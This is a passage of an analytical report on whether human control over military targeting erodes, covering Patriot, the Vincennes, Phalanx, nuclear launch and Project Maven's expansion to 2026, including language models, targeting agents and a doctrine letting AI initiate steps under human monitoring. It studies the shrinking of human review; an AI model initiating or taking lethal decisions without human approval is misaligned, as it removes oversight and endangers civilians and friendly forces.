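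Someone must also want the speed more than they fear the mistakes. Commanders already worry about hitting friendly troops, and Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that autonomous weapons could do so faster than anyone could intervene. Few decisions have a tighter deadline than whether to use nuclear weapons, yet the major nuclear powers seem to agree that this decision must stay in human hands. So time pressure alone does not lead militaries to remove the person when a mistake would be catastrophic. But commanders may be less afraid of striking a truck by mistake.

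The claim about small steps is the hardest to judge. Volokh himself says that slippery slopes would be unlikely if decision-makers were rational and had unlimited time and simple preferences, because people who oppose the last step today would still oppose it tomorrow and would stop in time. An armed force is in some ways better placed to stop than an electorate, because it has a hierarchy and one office could record every change and compare the latest version with the original. Perry World House argues that armed forces can also govern how their people use AI, through testing, doctrine and training, to a degree that companies cannot.

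The officers who adopt a tool are seldom the ones who later decide how far to extend it. Volokh makes the same objection to the reassurance that "we" can always stop later, because different people will be deciding by then. He also accepts that a first step can fail and make people more sceptical of the second, so a bad accident could reverse the expansion. And if a change of settings removes the approval step, another change can restore it, provided the force still has skilled reviewers.

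### What the three views disagree about

Most of the disagreement comes down to six questions of fact.

| Question | If support roles stay limited | If the machine's role grows | If limits survive only in name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did past limits hold? | Older automated weapons kept to narrow targets and settings | Each exception made the next one easier | The rules stayed while the operator's part shrank |
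| Where does the saved time go? | Into closer review | Into more strikes, until review is the slowest step and goes | Into more strikes, with approvals that take seconds |
| Do cut radio links force autonomy? | Forces restore the link or call off the attack | Weapons get permission to finish alone | The decision to launch comes to count as control |
| Does testing hold the line? | Systems that fail stay out of use | Each pass becomes an argument for the next step | Testers examine the software and ignore the reviewer |
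| Do rivals compel matching? | Rivals face the same unreliability and hold back too | Nobody can afford to be slower | States match each other's tempo and keep the signature |
| Do written limits bind? | Commanders obey and legislators enforce | Officials waive or rewrite them | Everyone complies, because the wording allows almost anything |

Radio links raise a separate question from speed. An enemy who jams the signal between a drone and its operator removes the human from the loop, whatever either side's policy is. ARI considers this the strongest military case for autonomy, since a drone that needs its operator may stop working. But with the link jammed, nobody can call the weapon back if it makes a mistake. Formal models of arms races bear on the question about rivals, though applying them requires knowing how well each side can see what the other has built.

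Congress is already working on written limits. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a committee approved such rules. At a Washington hearing that September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). To address that concern, a law that reserves the decision for a human would also have to specify how much time and information that human must have.

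## Older automated weapons: which limits lasted

Decades before modern AI, armed forces had weapons that could pick a target and fire without a person's approval. Officers had to decide whether to let them do so, and the record of those decisions shows which limits lasted.

### Patriot's automatic mode

The US Army fielded the Patriot air-defence system in January 1984. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, traces this mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that served briefly in the 1970s. Once someone authorised Safeguard to engage, its computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks that was reasonable for a nuclear war at the edge of space, but Patriot covers lower altitudes, where airliners and friendly jets also fly. His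 early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army instructed crews not to use it. Patriot had the mode anyway because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergency.

That limit lasted seven years. In the 1991 Gulf War Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for a person to take part in each step of an interception, so crews switched Patriot to automatic mode. Officials announced that Patriot had destroyed 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report put the share destroyed below 9 percent, as Bode and Watts note in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). The Army was still pleased with Patriot. It kept relying on the automatic mode, cut the crews' training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. Hawley wrote a paper in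 1992 about the dangers and argued with the people who developed the system and its training, but did not persuade them. This looks like the change in attitudes that Volokh describes, in which people came to assume that the mode was sound in general after crews had used it for one urgent purpose.

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, Patriot's job was again to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Late on 22 March, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile.

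The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, which made them broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The Tornado's "identification friend or foe" device, which answers a coded radio challenge, had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the crew did not know about. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted version of the check.

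The Patriot crew could see very little of this. According to MIT Technology Review, their display showed the computer's conclusions as icons, and the icon they saw was an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of what else was in the air. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired and killed both airmen. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. According to the ministry, the crew launched the missile, so the failure lay more in how little human review the computer's classification received than in authority given to the machine.

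Commanders then added a safeguard. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, radar interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Hawley thinks the officer did not know, or forgot under pressure, that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead of a missile, and the pilot died. In a third incident, a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16, whose pilot fired first and disabled the battery, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

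The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage. But coalition aircraft also flew some 41,000 sorties in the same campaign. If the software had mistaken even one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. A crew that fired at everything labelled a missile would then have been firing at a friendly aircraft almost a third of the time. In fact, two of Patriot's eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 percent, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

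After a Patriot battery shot down the F-18, the Air Force, which controlled air operations, barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing recommended running the systems manually and acknowledged that earlier exercises had shown that the system positively identified too few aircraft. Similar restrictions on firing were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017. This is good evidence that commanders take authority back from machines that prove unreliable, but in this case doing so turned out to carry little risk. Hawley thinks the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles rarely leave time to ask permission, but there were no more missiles to stop.

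The formal rule had little effect in these cases. Bode and Watts note that since 1987 American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defence uses lethal force, but that nobody has defined the phrase. In Hawley's experience, developers and users consider even a "warm body" at the control station adequate human control. He argues that a badly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automated one, whatever its settings.

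*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors write it to a fixed specification, and soldiers mostly try it near the end, when changing the design costs too much. Hawley recalls an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the panel. In 1991 a software timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran caused a Patriot at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia to fail to intercept a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists had written a fix but did not hurry to install it, since they doubted anyone would run the computer that long without a restart. On this account, designers and procurement officials have determined much of what an operator can check years before a commander chooses a mode.

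### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a computerized system that tracks ships and aircraft and controls the weapons used against them. Aegis tracked the airliner's movements correctly, but the crew misread them and the captain decided to fire.

The captain had reasons to fear waiting. Fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, after the crew had watched the jet for an hour. The Navy had since given captains more freedom to shoot. The *Vincennes* was also fighting Iranian gunboats that morning. The airliner had taken off from an airport that military aircraft also used. It appeared on radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire at 10:51.

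During those four minutes, Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to a US Navy attack jet that was landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change. The crew reported a fighter descending towards the ship, but the plane was climbing in a civilian air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, and nobody senior checked the reading. The mistake may have begun when someone looked up the old number and found the jet losing height, though accounts still differ. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated the error in public, first saying that the plane had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. The Navy's investigator found that it had been at 10,000 feet and climbing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

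The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had the same radar data but held fire because he thought the plane was not behaving like a combat aircraft. Unlike the *Vincennes*, the *Sides* did not have Aegis and was not exchanging fire with gunboats. Either difference might explain why only the *Vincennes* fired, so the comparison does not show whether the extra automation did harm.

The Pentagon promised to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, but disciplined no one, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Correct data did not help the crew, who had four minutes and expected an attack. The case counts against the assumption that a support role is safe because a person makes the decision. No authority had passed to the machine, so its role had not expanded in that sense.

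### Phalanx and other close-in defences

In the 1970s navies worried that their defences reacted too slowly to sea-skimming missiles. Several countries responded with short-range automatic weapons: the French Crotale entered service in 1978, the Soviet AK-630M in 1979 and the American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, in 1980. Watts told the UK Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that once a crew puts Phalanx in automatic mode, it can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. Bode and Watts give a response time of around six seconds for several such weapons.

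Navies therefore gave up approving each shot about 45 years ago, but the limit on what the automatic mode is for has lasted. Someone has to switch it on, it protects only a small area around the ship, and few harmless things fly low and fast straight at a warship. Faster missiles keep creating demand for more automation, which manufacturers have supplied, but largely for the same task. A 2016 upgrade, for instance, reportedly let the Goalkeeper gun detect targets sooner, time its shots better and switch targets faster. With a much longer range, these guns would have had the same problem as Patriot in telling friends from enemies. An article in War on the Rocks uses ship self-defence as an example of a task that can go better without a human in the loop, and a person could probably add little in six seconds.

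### The Tomahawk that searched for ships

In the 1980s the US Navy fielded a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile for sinking ships far beyond the horizon. The missile's sensors determined which ship it hit, after the crew had launched it in the general direction of an enemy ship. According to the reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, the missile began to fly a winding search pattern some way short of the ship's expected position, scanning for enemy radar signals and using its own radar to lock on to a ship.

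The missile's long range made it attractive but also made it harder to hit the right ship. At three-quarters of the speed of sound, it needed about half an hour to cover its effective range of 250 nautical miles. A warship doing 30 knots travels 15 miles in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of some 700 square miles, along with any merchant ships in the area. Naval Gazing (2020), a naval history site, explains that a missile that attacked the first ship it found might hit the wrong ship in an enemy group, or one with no part in the war. The obvious remedy was a receiver set to detect the intended ship's radar emissions, but this works only if that ship has its radar on.

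The Navy removed the missiles from its warships in 1994, according to CSIS. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes their short service to the difficulty of identifying and targeting ships several hundred miles away, which was beyond the fleet's abilities "at the time". That objection weakens once a navy can identify ships from a distance. The Soviet Union had also dissolved in 1991, which removed the missile's main targets. The withdrawal shows that a navy can give up an autonomous weapon, but not that it would do so with an enemy fleet at sea.

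### Nuclear launch

Both superpowers had reasons to automate nuclear launch. Warning times were short, and a first strike could kill the leaders who would order a reply. Yet both generally kept a person in charge throughout the Cold War. Even Safeguard, a US missile defense system whose interceptors carried nuclear warheads, needed human approval to fire.

False alarms gave the United States and the Soviet Union good reason to keep people in control of nuclear launches. In 1979 American warning computers showed a major Soviet attack after someone had inserted data from a training tape, and the United States began preparing to retaliate before the mistake was discovered. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system signalled an American launch, an episode that Scharre recounts in *Army of None*. The Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and the country was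 on alert for retaliation. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, but a machine with authority to act on it could have started a nuclear war.

The partial exception is Perimeter, or the "dead hand", which the Soviet Union put into service in the mid-1980s. Published accounts disagree about how automatic it was. In the usual version, leaders would activate it during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the system lost contact with the high command, launch authority would pass to a few officers in a bunker. Determining whether the conditions for retaliation existed would have been automated, but people would still have sent the order. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared losing its leadership in a first strike. It might also have made leaders less hasty, since they could wait out a doubtful warning without giving up the chance to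 retaliate.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat it as a precedent for automating launch decisions. They think such automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind, even though several countries have recently given assurances that humans will continue to make these decisions.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Were targets easy to tell apart? | Who would suffer from a mistake? | Was a rival pressing? | What happened to the limit? |
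|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1984–2003 | No, friendly jets shared the sky | The user's own side | Yes | Gave way in 1991; commanders tightened control again in 2003 |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | No, airliners shared the sky | Mainly foreign civilians | Yes | A person kept the decision and got it wrong |
| Phalanx, from 1980 | Mostly | Anything friendly that resembled a missile | Yes | No approval of each shot, but the task stayed narrow |
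| Anti-ship Tomahawk, 1980s–1994 | No | Neutral ships, and the user, who wasted a missile | Much less after 1991 | The Navy withdrew the weapon |
| Nuclear launch | No, warnings could be false | Everyone, including the user | Yes | People kept the decision, with Perimeter a partial exception |

The limits lasted where targets were physically distinct, where a mistake would be ruinous for the side that made it, or where there was no longer a rival. One of these conditions seems to have been enough. Limits on nuclear launch lasted even though the targets weren't distinct and the rival remained, because a mistake would have been ruinous.

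However, the harm a mistake could do only restrains people who expect mistakes. Patriot's errors were always going to endanger friendly pilots, yet the Army relied on the automatic mode for twelve years because it trusted the system, despite reports of close calls in 1991 and similar incidents in later tests. The rules changed only after two shootdowns. With a newer system that has a good reputation, the same risk might do little to restrain anyone until the first accident.

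Navies accept that the Phalanx gun fires by itself because its targets are distinct. Its task stayed narrow, but it lost human approval of each shot, which is the limit most people want to protect. Nuclear forces kept human approval even though their warning data were unreliable. Phalanx is therefore evidence only that limits on targets can last.

Bode and Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems from several countries and argue that operators' control has gradually declined even though the task stayed the same. Successive software updates gave the machine more to do, until the operator mostly watched and could object. The Russian S-400 reportedly responds in nine or ten seconds and can engage 36 targets at once. People involved in designing an Indian missile-defence system have said it needs a person only to abort an interception. At least 89 armed forces operate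 air defences of some kind, and Bode and Watts think this routine use has made a minimal human role seem normal.

An Iranian case supports them. On 8 January 2020 the crew of a Tor-M1 missile system shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran. Iran said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, tried and failed to reach his superiors for permission to fire, and had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, which would mean a person made this decision too.

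Bode and Watts's argument is strongest for Patriot, where the instructions, training and crews' experience all changed over two decades and Hawley watched it happen. It is weaker for the other systems. A single response time for each system measures how quickly the machine can act, so it cannot show that operators used to do more. Phalanx crews may have had little control to lose, since they never had time to think about a missile seconds from the ship. Bode and Watts warn that they relied on manufacturers, the press and other open sources, and that the rules crews follow in each mode are often unclear. They also included some systems because those systems had shot down airliners.

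Five cases are too few to separate three explanations, and they are not a random sample. Patriot and the *Vincennes* are well documented because they killed people by mistake and inquiries followed. Such a record would not include a crew that left a weapon in automatic mode for years without an accident, or a commander who quietly refused to switch it on. Most of the weapons are American because the United States publishes more than most countries do. Some forces adopted autonomy outside self-defence long ago, as with the Israeli Harpy, which attacks radar emitters on its own.

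These older weapons also resemble today's support tools only loosely. Aegis aboard the *Vincennes* was the only one that worked much like a decision-support system. With Patriot or Phalanx, someone had to switch on the automatic mode, so commanders had a specific step they could forbid. Reviews of a ranked target list can get shorter without anyone changing a setting, so the older weapons may overstate how well limits on targeting software would last.

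## Project Maven and US targeting doctrine, 2017 to 2026

The US military's main targeting software began as a tool for analyzing drone video. On 26 April 2017, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work, who had predicted that a race for speed would lead to machines with lethal authority, signed a memorandum creating a team known as Project Maven. The team's "first task" was to automate part of the analysis of drone footage from the campaign against Islamic State.

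Maven started in a clear support role, and much of what it did was work that nobody had been doing. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States had more cameras in the air than trained people to watch the video, and some footage went unwatched, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

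Work's phrase "first task" implied that others would follow, so Maven's later growth did not break a promise he had made. Google, which supplied image-recognition software, came closer to promising a limit. In March 2018, after its involvement became public, the company said that its technology flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only". This described what the software did with an image but did not address what an officer might do next with a truck it had marked. Thousands of Google employees protested, and in June the company said it would not renew the contract. Palantir took over as the main contractor soon afterwards, and by 2026 Google had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

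### One map in place of many screens

Project Maven still includes the models that recognize objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the software platform that Palantir built around them, and people now usually mean the platform when they say "Maven".

The platform's first large addition was data fusion. A targeting team might need drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports, all from systems with incompatible formats. Analysts sometimes had to carry printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that his people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Maven puts data from these sources on one map. At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024.

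In exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison is an often-cited measure of Maven's effect, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use it to show how much time AI could save elsewhere.

If Cukor's percentages applied to the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people would have done about as much analysis as 60 people analyzing full time. Software that only gathered data should therefore have left enough analysis for 60 people, but the new cell had 20. Cukor's figures are loose and describe a different setting, and the new cell was working in an exercise rather than a war. Still, the gap suggests that the software also took over some of the analysis, or that the smaller team spent less time on each target.

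Goldfarb and Lindsay expect demand for human judgment to rise as prediction becomes easier. The exercise provides little support for this unless the Army moved the other 1,980 people to work that needed more judgment.

### From finding a target to arranging a strike

Maven also came to nominate targets. Its models search live drone and satellite images and draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and a person checks each label. Analysts used to do this first search themselves. Central Command was using Maven in combat by February 2024, when Schuyler Moore, the command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Moore also said that a person checked the result of every step involving AI before it passed to the next.

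In the same interview, Moore described trials of software that recommended which weapons to use and in what order to attack. The software often did worse than people.

Two years later, software that pairs targets with weapons was part of the standard system. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, a user picks a target the software has detected and sees which aircraft or other weapons are within reach. An algorithm ranks them, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to do this across eight or nine systems, "literally moving detections left and right".

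That copying was slow, but each handover meant that another person saw the target and might have noticed that something was wrong. When one user can go from detection to order on one screen, those accidental checks disappear. A commander can replace them with deliberate checks, though these would slow the process somewhat.

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's large language model Claude to classified networks, and Claude then powered Maven's language functions. Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer at the agency that analyses satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can look for patterns across thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. Staff officers used to do this by reading reports and arguing about them. This work is closer to the decision to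 strike than counting trucks is, and it is harder to check because analysts can't compare a guess about intentions with an image.

Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to Manson's account in GZERO Media (2026). These figures are the software's capacity, not the number of targets attacked. Manson thinks the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour or judgment, but gives no measurement of either. It seems to base this claim on how easily users can inspect the software's labels. Even an easy check takes time, though, and there is now more to check.

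### The spread of 2026

By March 2026 Maven was in use at every combatant command, the type of headquarters that runs American operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven* (Manson, 2026) reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg, in a memo of 9 March, directed that Maven become a *program of record* by the end of September. A program of record is a formally approved program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget.

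The new status gives Maven stable funding. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for managing weapons fire. A regular budget can give a program the kind of constituency that ARI warns about. But Feinberg's memo also said the change would allow rigorous testing standards and clarify who is accountable for performance. Those standards would come at least two years after Maven was first used in combat.

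The number of Maven users rose quickly, from reportedly more than 20,000 in May 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. The 2026 figures come from James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol linked the increase to the war with Iran, in which Maven helped the military strike thousands of targets. The war probably did attract users, but the number had already more than doubled in the eight months before January, so commands seem to have wanted Maven even without a war.

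Maven also displaced other software, which makes it harder to abandon. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quoted Stanley as saying that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. A headquarters that came to distrust Maven in 2024 could presumably have returned to the older tools, however clumsy. If those tools lose their funding and trained users, a headquarters that stops using Maven may have to work on paper.

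In October the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorized personnel their own Maven accounts. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the order describes Maven's data as supporting "all Joint functions". American doctrine lists seven such functions, from intelligence to supply, and only one, fires, is about using weapons. Stanley told the September conference that his job was no longer just "the tactical use cases" and that the weak point was now logistics, back to procurement.

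A user count of 100,000 includes supply sergeants looking up fuel stocks as well as officers ordering strikes, so it doesn't measure how many people are picking targets. The growth in users is plain evidence of wider scope, but we can learn almost nothing about authority from it.

### Agents that search without being asked

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for planning and targeting. An AI agent is software that carries out a task on a user's behalf, often over many steps. The agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The announcement also states that Agent Network "does not autonomously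 select or strike targets". Palantir is a main contractor, along with Lumbra, a newer company.

In the Pentagon's Maven demonstrations, the process starts when a user selects a target. An agent that scans continuously can start it unprompted by detecting something, flagging it for a commander, and drafting options. The agent then replaces people in deciding when to look and what to ask. People can also get those decisions wrong, and a staff that asks the wrong question can miss an attack. But if the agent fails to flag something important, even a commander who carefully reviews every option will not catch the omission, because no option for it appears on the screen.

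Much of this was still a plan when the Pentagon announced it. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which Stanley heads, says developers will first build a framework for agents and then deploy "initial targeting agents within the first year". CDAO says the agents' uses will eventually range "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and MeriTalk reported that they would include "predictive targeting" under human supervision. The word "execution" fits awkwardly with the promise about striking, since the kill chain includes the strike. An agent could help execute the kill chain without firing anything, for instance by finding a tanker aircraft or passing on an order that a commander has already approved, but the phrase does not rule out a larger role.

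It is unclear whether such agents would be good enough to trust. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argued in 2025 that such agents have a mathematical limit. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, or piece of text, that it produces, so it must fail at any task that needs more computation than its tokens allow. This limit applies to short answers, but it is less of an obstacle for an agent that can write out long reasoning and run other programs. Agents have since finished software work that takes a skilled person a day or more. However, an agent that must produce options "within seconds" has less time for long reasoning, so the limit may matter most for the tasks the Pentagon wants done fastest.

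A Defense Department intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network told Defense One that many offices are letting people build their own agents, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. Maven already offers a tool for building functions on top of a language model without writing code. An officer could use something like it to sort incoming reports by urgency, and the next shift could start to treat the top of that list as the list of targets, without anyone in Washington having approved a new targeting tool. This would be the kind of small, unnoticed step Volokh describes, except that thousands of people can now take it.

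### The revised targeting doctrine

On the day of the Agent Network announcement, Bloomberg's Katrina Manson reported that the Pentagon had approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. The public edition is still the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which guides commanders in choosing targets and matching them with weapons. It divides the work into six phases: setting objectives, developing targets, analysing which weapons would suit them, obtaining the commander's decision, carrying out the mission, and assessing the results. Commanders should follow doctrine unless circumstances give them good reason not to. Doctrine does not cover buying software or approving weapons for use.

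The new text describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" as an evolution from today's "human in the loop" systems. Wondrasek (2026) quotes those words from the Bloomberg report in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article for a software company, and concludes that humans have moved from initiating strikes to monitoring strikes that AI initiates.

The quoted words do not go that far, because they refer only to "actions", and most actions in a six-phase process are not strikes. Software might send a drone back for a second look, open a file on a possible target, ask an artillery unit how many shells it has, or order a launch. A person could monitor any of these, but only ordering a launch would give the software authority over force. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a French-language account of the same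 Bloomberg report, gives the narrower reading, that AI could start certain steps of the process under a person's supervision.

Even on the narrower reading, this differs from the process Moore described in 2024, in which a person checked the end of each step before the next began. If the software may start the next step without waiting for a person, someone who is busy or asleep has in effect agreed to it. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this moves strike preparation past level five. The consequences depend on which steps the Pentagon has in mind. An unnecessary drone flight wastes fuel, but if the software opens a target file, fills it in and matches it with a weapon, the commander may mistake the result for careful staff work.

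One reason given for the change is that AI could "increase the tempo of operations", according to the doctrine as Wondrasek quotes it. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, but Wondrasek notes that it offers no ethical guidelines for resolving them. A representative of the Joint Chiefs told Bloomberg that the revision took several years and drew on lessons from past operations. If so, the wording was probably not a hurried response to the Iran war.

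A defense official also told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's existing AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. This is consistent with the doctrine's passage on AI initiating actions, which is about what the armed forces may field later. For the same reason, the doctrine does not contradict Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who told the Senate Armed Services Committee in April, the month the doctrine was approved, that "AI is not making lethal decisions" and that "humans make decisions".

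Hegseth described current practice but did not promise that it would last. Admiral Cooper of Central Command had gone further in March, writing that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Neither statement is binding. According to CNN's report on Hegseth's testimony, the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the kill chain they may use AI.

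### How far authority has moved

| Date | What was new | Human task it replaced | Kind of expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Marking objects in drone video | Watching all the footage | None, the original role |
| By 2024 | Fusing data on one map | Collecting data from separate systems | Wider scope |
| By February 2024 | Nominating targets in combat | The first search for targets | Wider scope, nearer the decision |
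| From November 2024 | Language models | Reading reports and drafting courses of action | Wider scope, nearer the decision |
| By March 2026 | Ranking weapons for a target | Drawing up strike options | Wider scope, nearer the decision |
| March to October 2026 | Permanent program, more users and functions | Mostly work in older software | Wider scope |
| Announced June 2026 | Agents that search continuously | Deciding when to look and what to ask | More authority over the search |
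| Approved April 2026, not known to be in use | AI that initiates actions | Starting a step in the process | More authority, perhaps only over preparation |

Most entries in the table show Maven's scope widening, and the record leaves little doubt about that. Whether the table also shows Maven gaining authority depends partly on which decisions count. If every choice counts, Maven had some authority from its first day, because marking some frames and not others determines what an analyst will look at, but that definition is too broad to be very useful. If only the decision to use force counts, nothing on the public record shows Maven taking it over.

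Video-sorting software would need three changes to become a weapon that picks its own targets: a targeting rule, a connection to a weapon, and removal of the wait for a person. Maven has made much progress on the first two. It helps select targets, and a user can order a strike from the screen that shows the detection, although in most cases a crew presumably still has to carry out the order. The third change has not been made. In 2017 none of them had been, so removing the human would have been a large engineering project. It would now be a much smaller one, even if nobody intends to do it.

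The Pentagon appears to have kept the decision with people through nine years of Maven's growth, including a major war, which is some evidence that support roles stay limited. But for most of that time the software was too weak to replace anyone. In Central Command's own trials, the software's weapon recommendations were still worse than people's in 2024, so the limit has been seriously tested for perhaps two years. Outsiders also can't easily check whether it holds, because the new doctrine is unpublished, the networks are classified, and the main evidence that people still decide comes from officials with a reason to say so.

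The Pentagon may also give AI more authority in a different program first. Manson told the Carnegie Endowment about a secret effort to turn jet skis into autonomous weapons. Swarm Forge, another of the Pentagon's flagship AI projects, aims to move new drone-swarm capabilities from development to trained operators within 90 days. If officials let an agent in Maven assign targets to such a swarm, the drones would fall under Directive 3000.09. Analysts of the directive already disagree about whether the agent would too.

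## Where the saved time goes, and what human review is worth

When software saves a targeting staff an hour, the staff can spend it checking the same targets more carefully or preparing more of them. The force can also use a smaller staff instead.

### Minutes for each target

A short formula gives the longest time that review can take if one reviewer handles each target:

minutes of review per target = 60 × reviewers ÷ targets per hour

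The US military has not published how many people review its targets, so suppose, for illustration, that a headquarters keeps 20 reviewers at their desks around the clock. At 1,000 targets a day, or about 42 an hour, each target gets at most 29 minutes of reviewer time. At 1,000 an hour, each gets at most 1.2 minutes.

| Targets in 24 hours | Basis for the number | Most time per target with 20 reviewers |
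|---|---|---|
| 342 | Average for the first 38 days of the 2026 Iran war | 84 minutes |
| 1,000 | First day of that war | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 | Maven's reported capacity with language models | 5.8 minutes |
| 24,000 | Hypothetical pace of 1,000 an hour | 1.2 minutes |

The real times would probably be shorter. Staffing 20 desks around the clock takes 60 people on eight-hour shifts. A force with only 20 reviewers would have less than ten minutes for each of 1,000 daily targets. Even with 60, each reviewer would have about ten minutes per target if an analyst, a lawyer and an officer all had to look at it. Reviewers also spend time on candidates that never become strikes.

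Adding reviewers doesn't give the commander more time to approve each strike. One person who approved 1,000 strikes in a day, without sleeping, would have 86 seconds for each. Commanders can delegate approval, but then more junior people make the decision.

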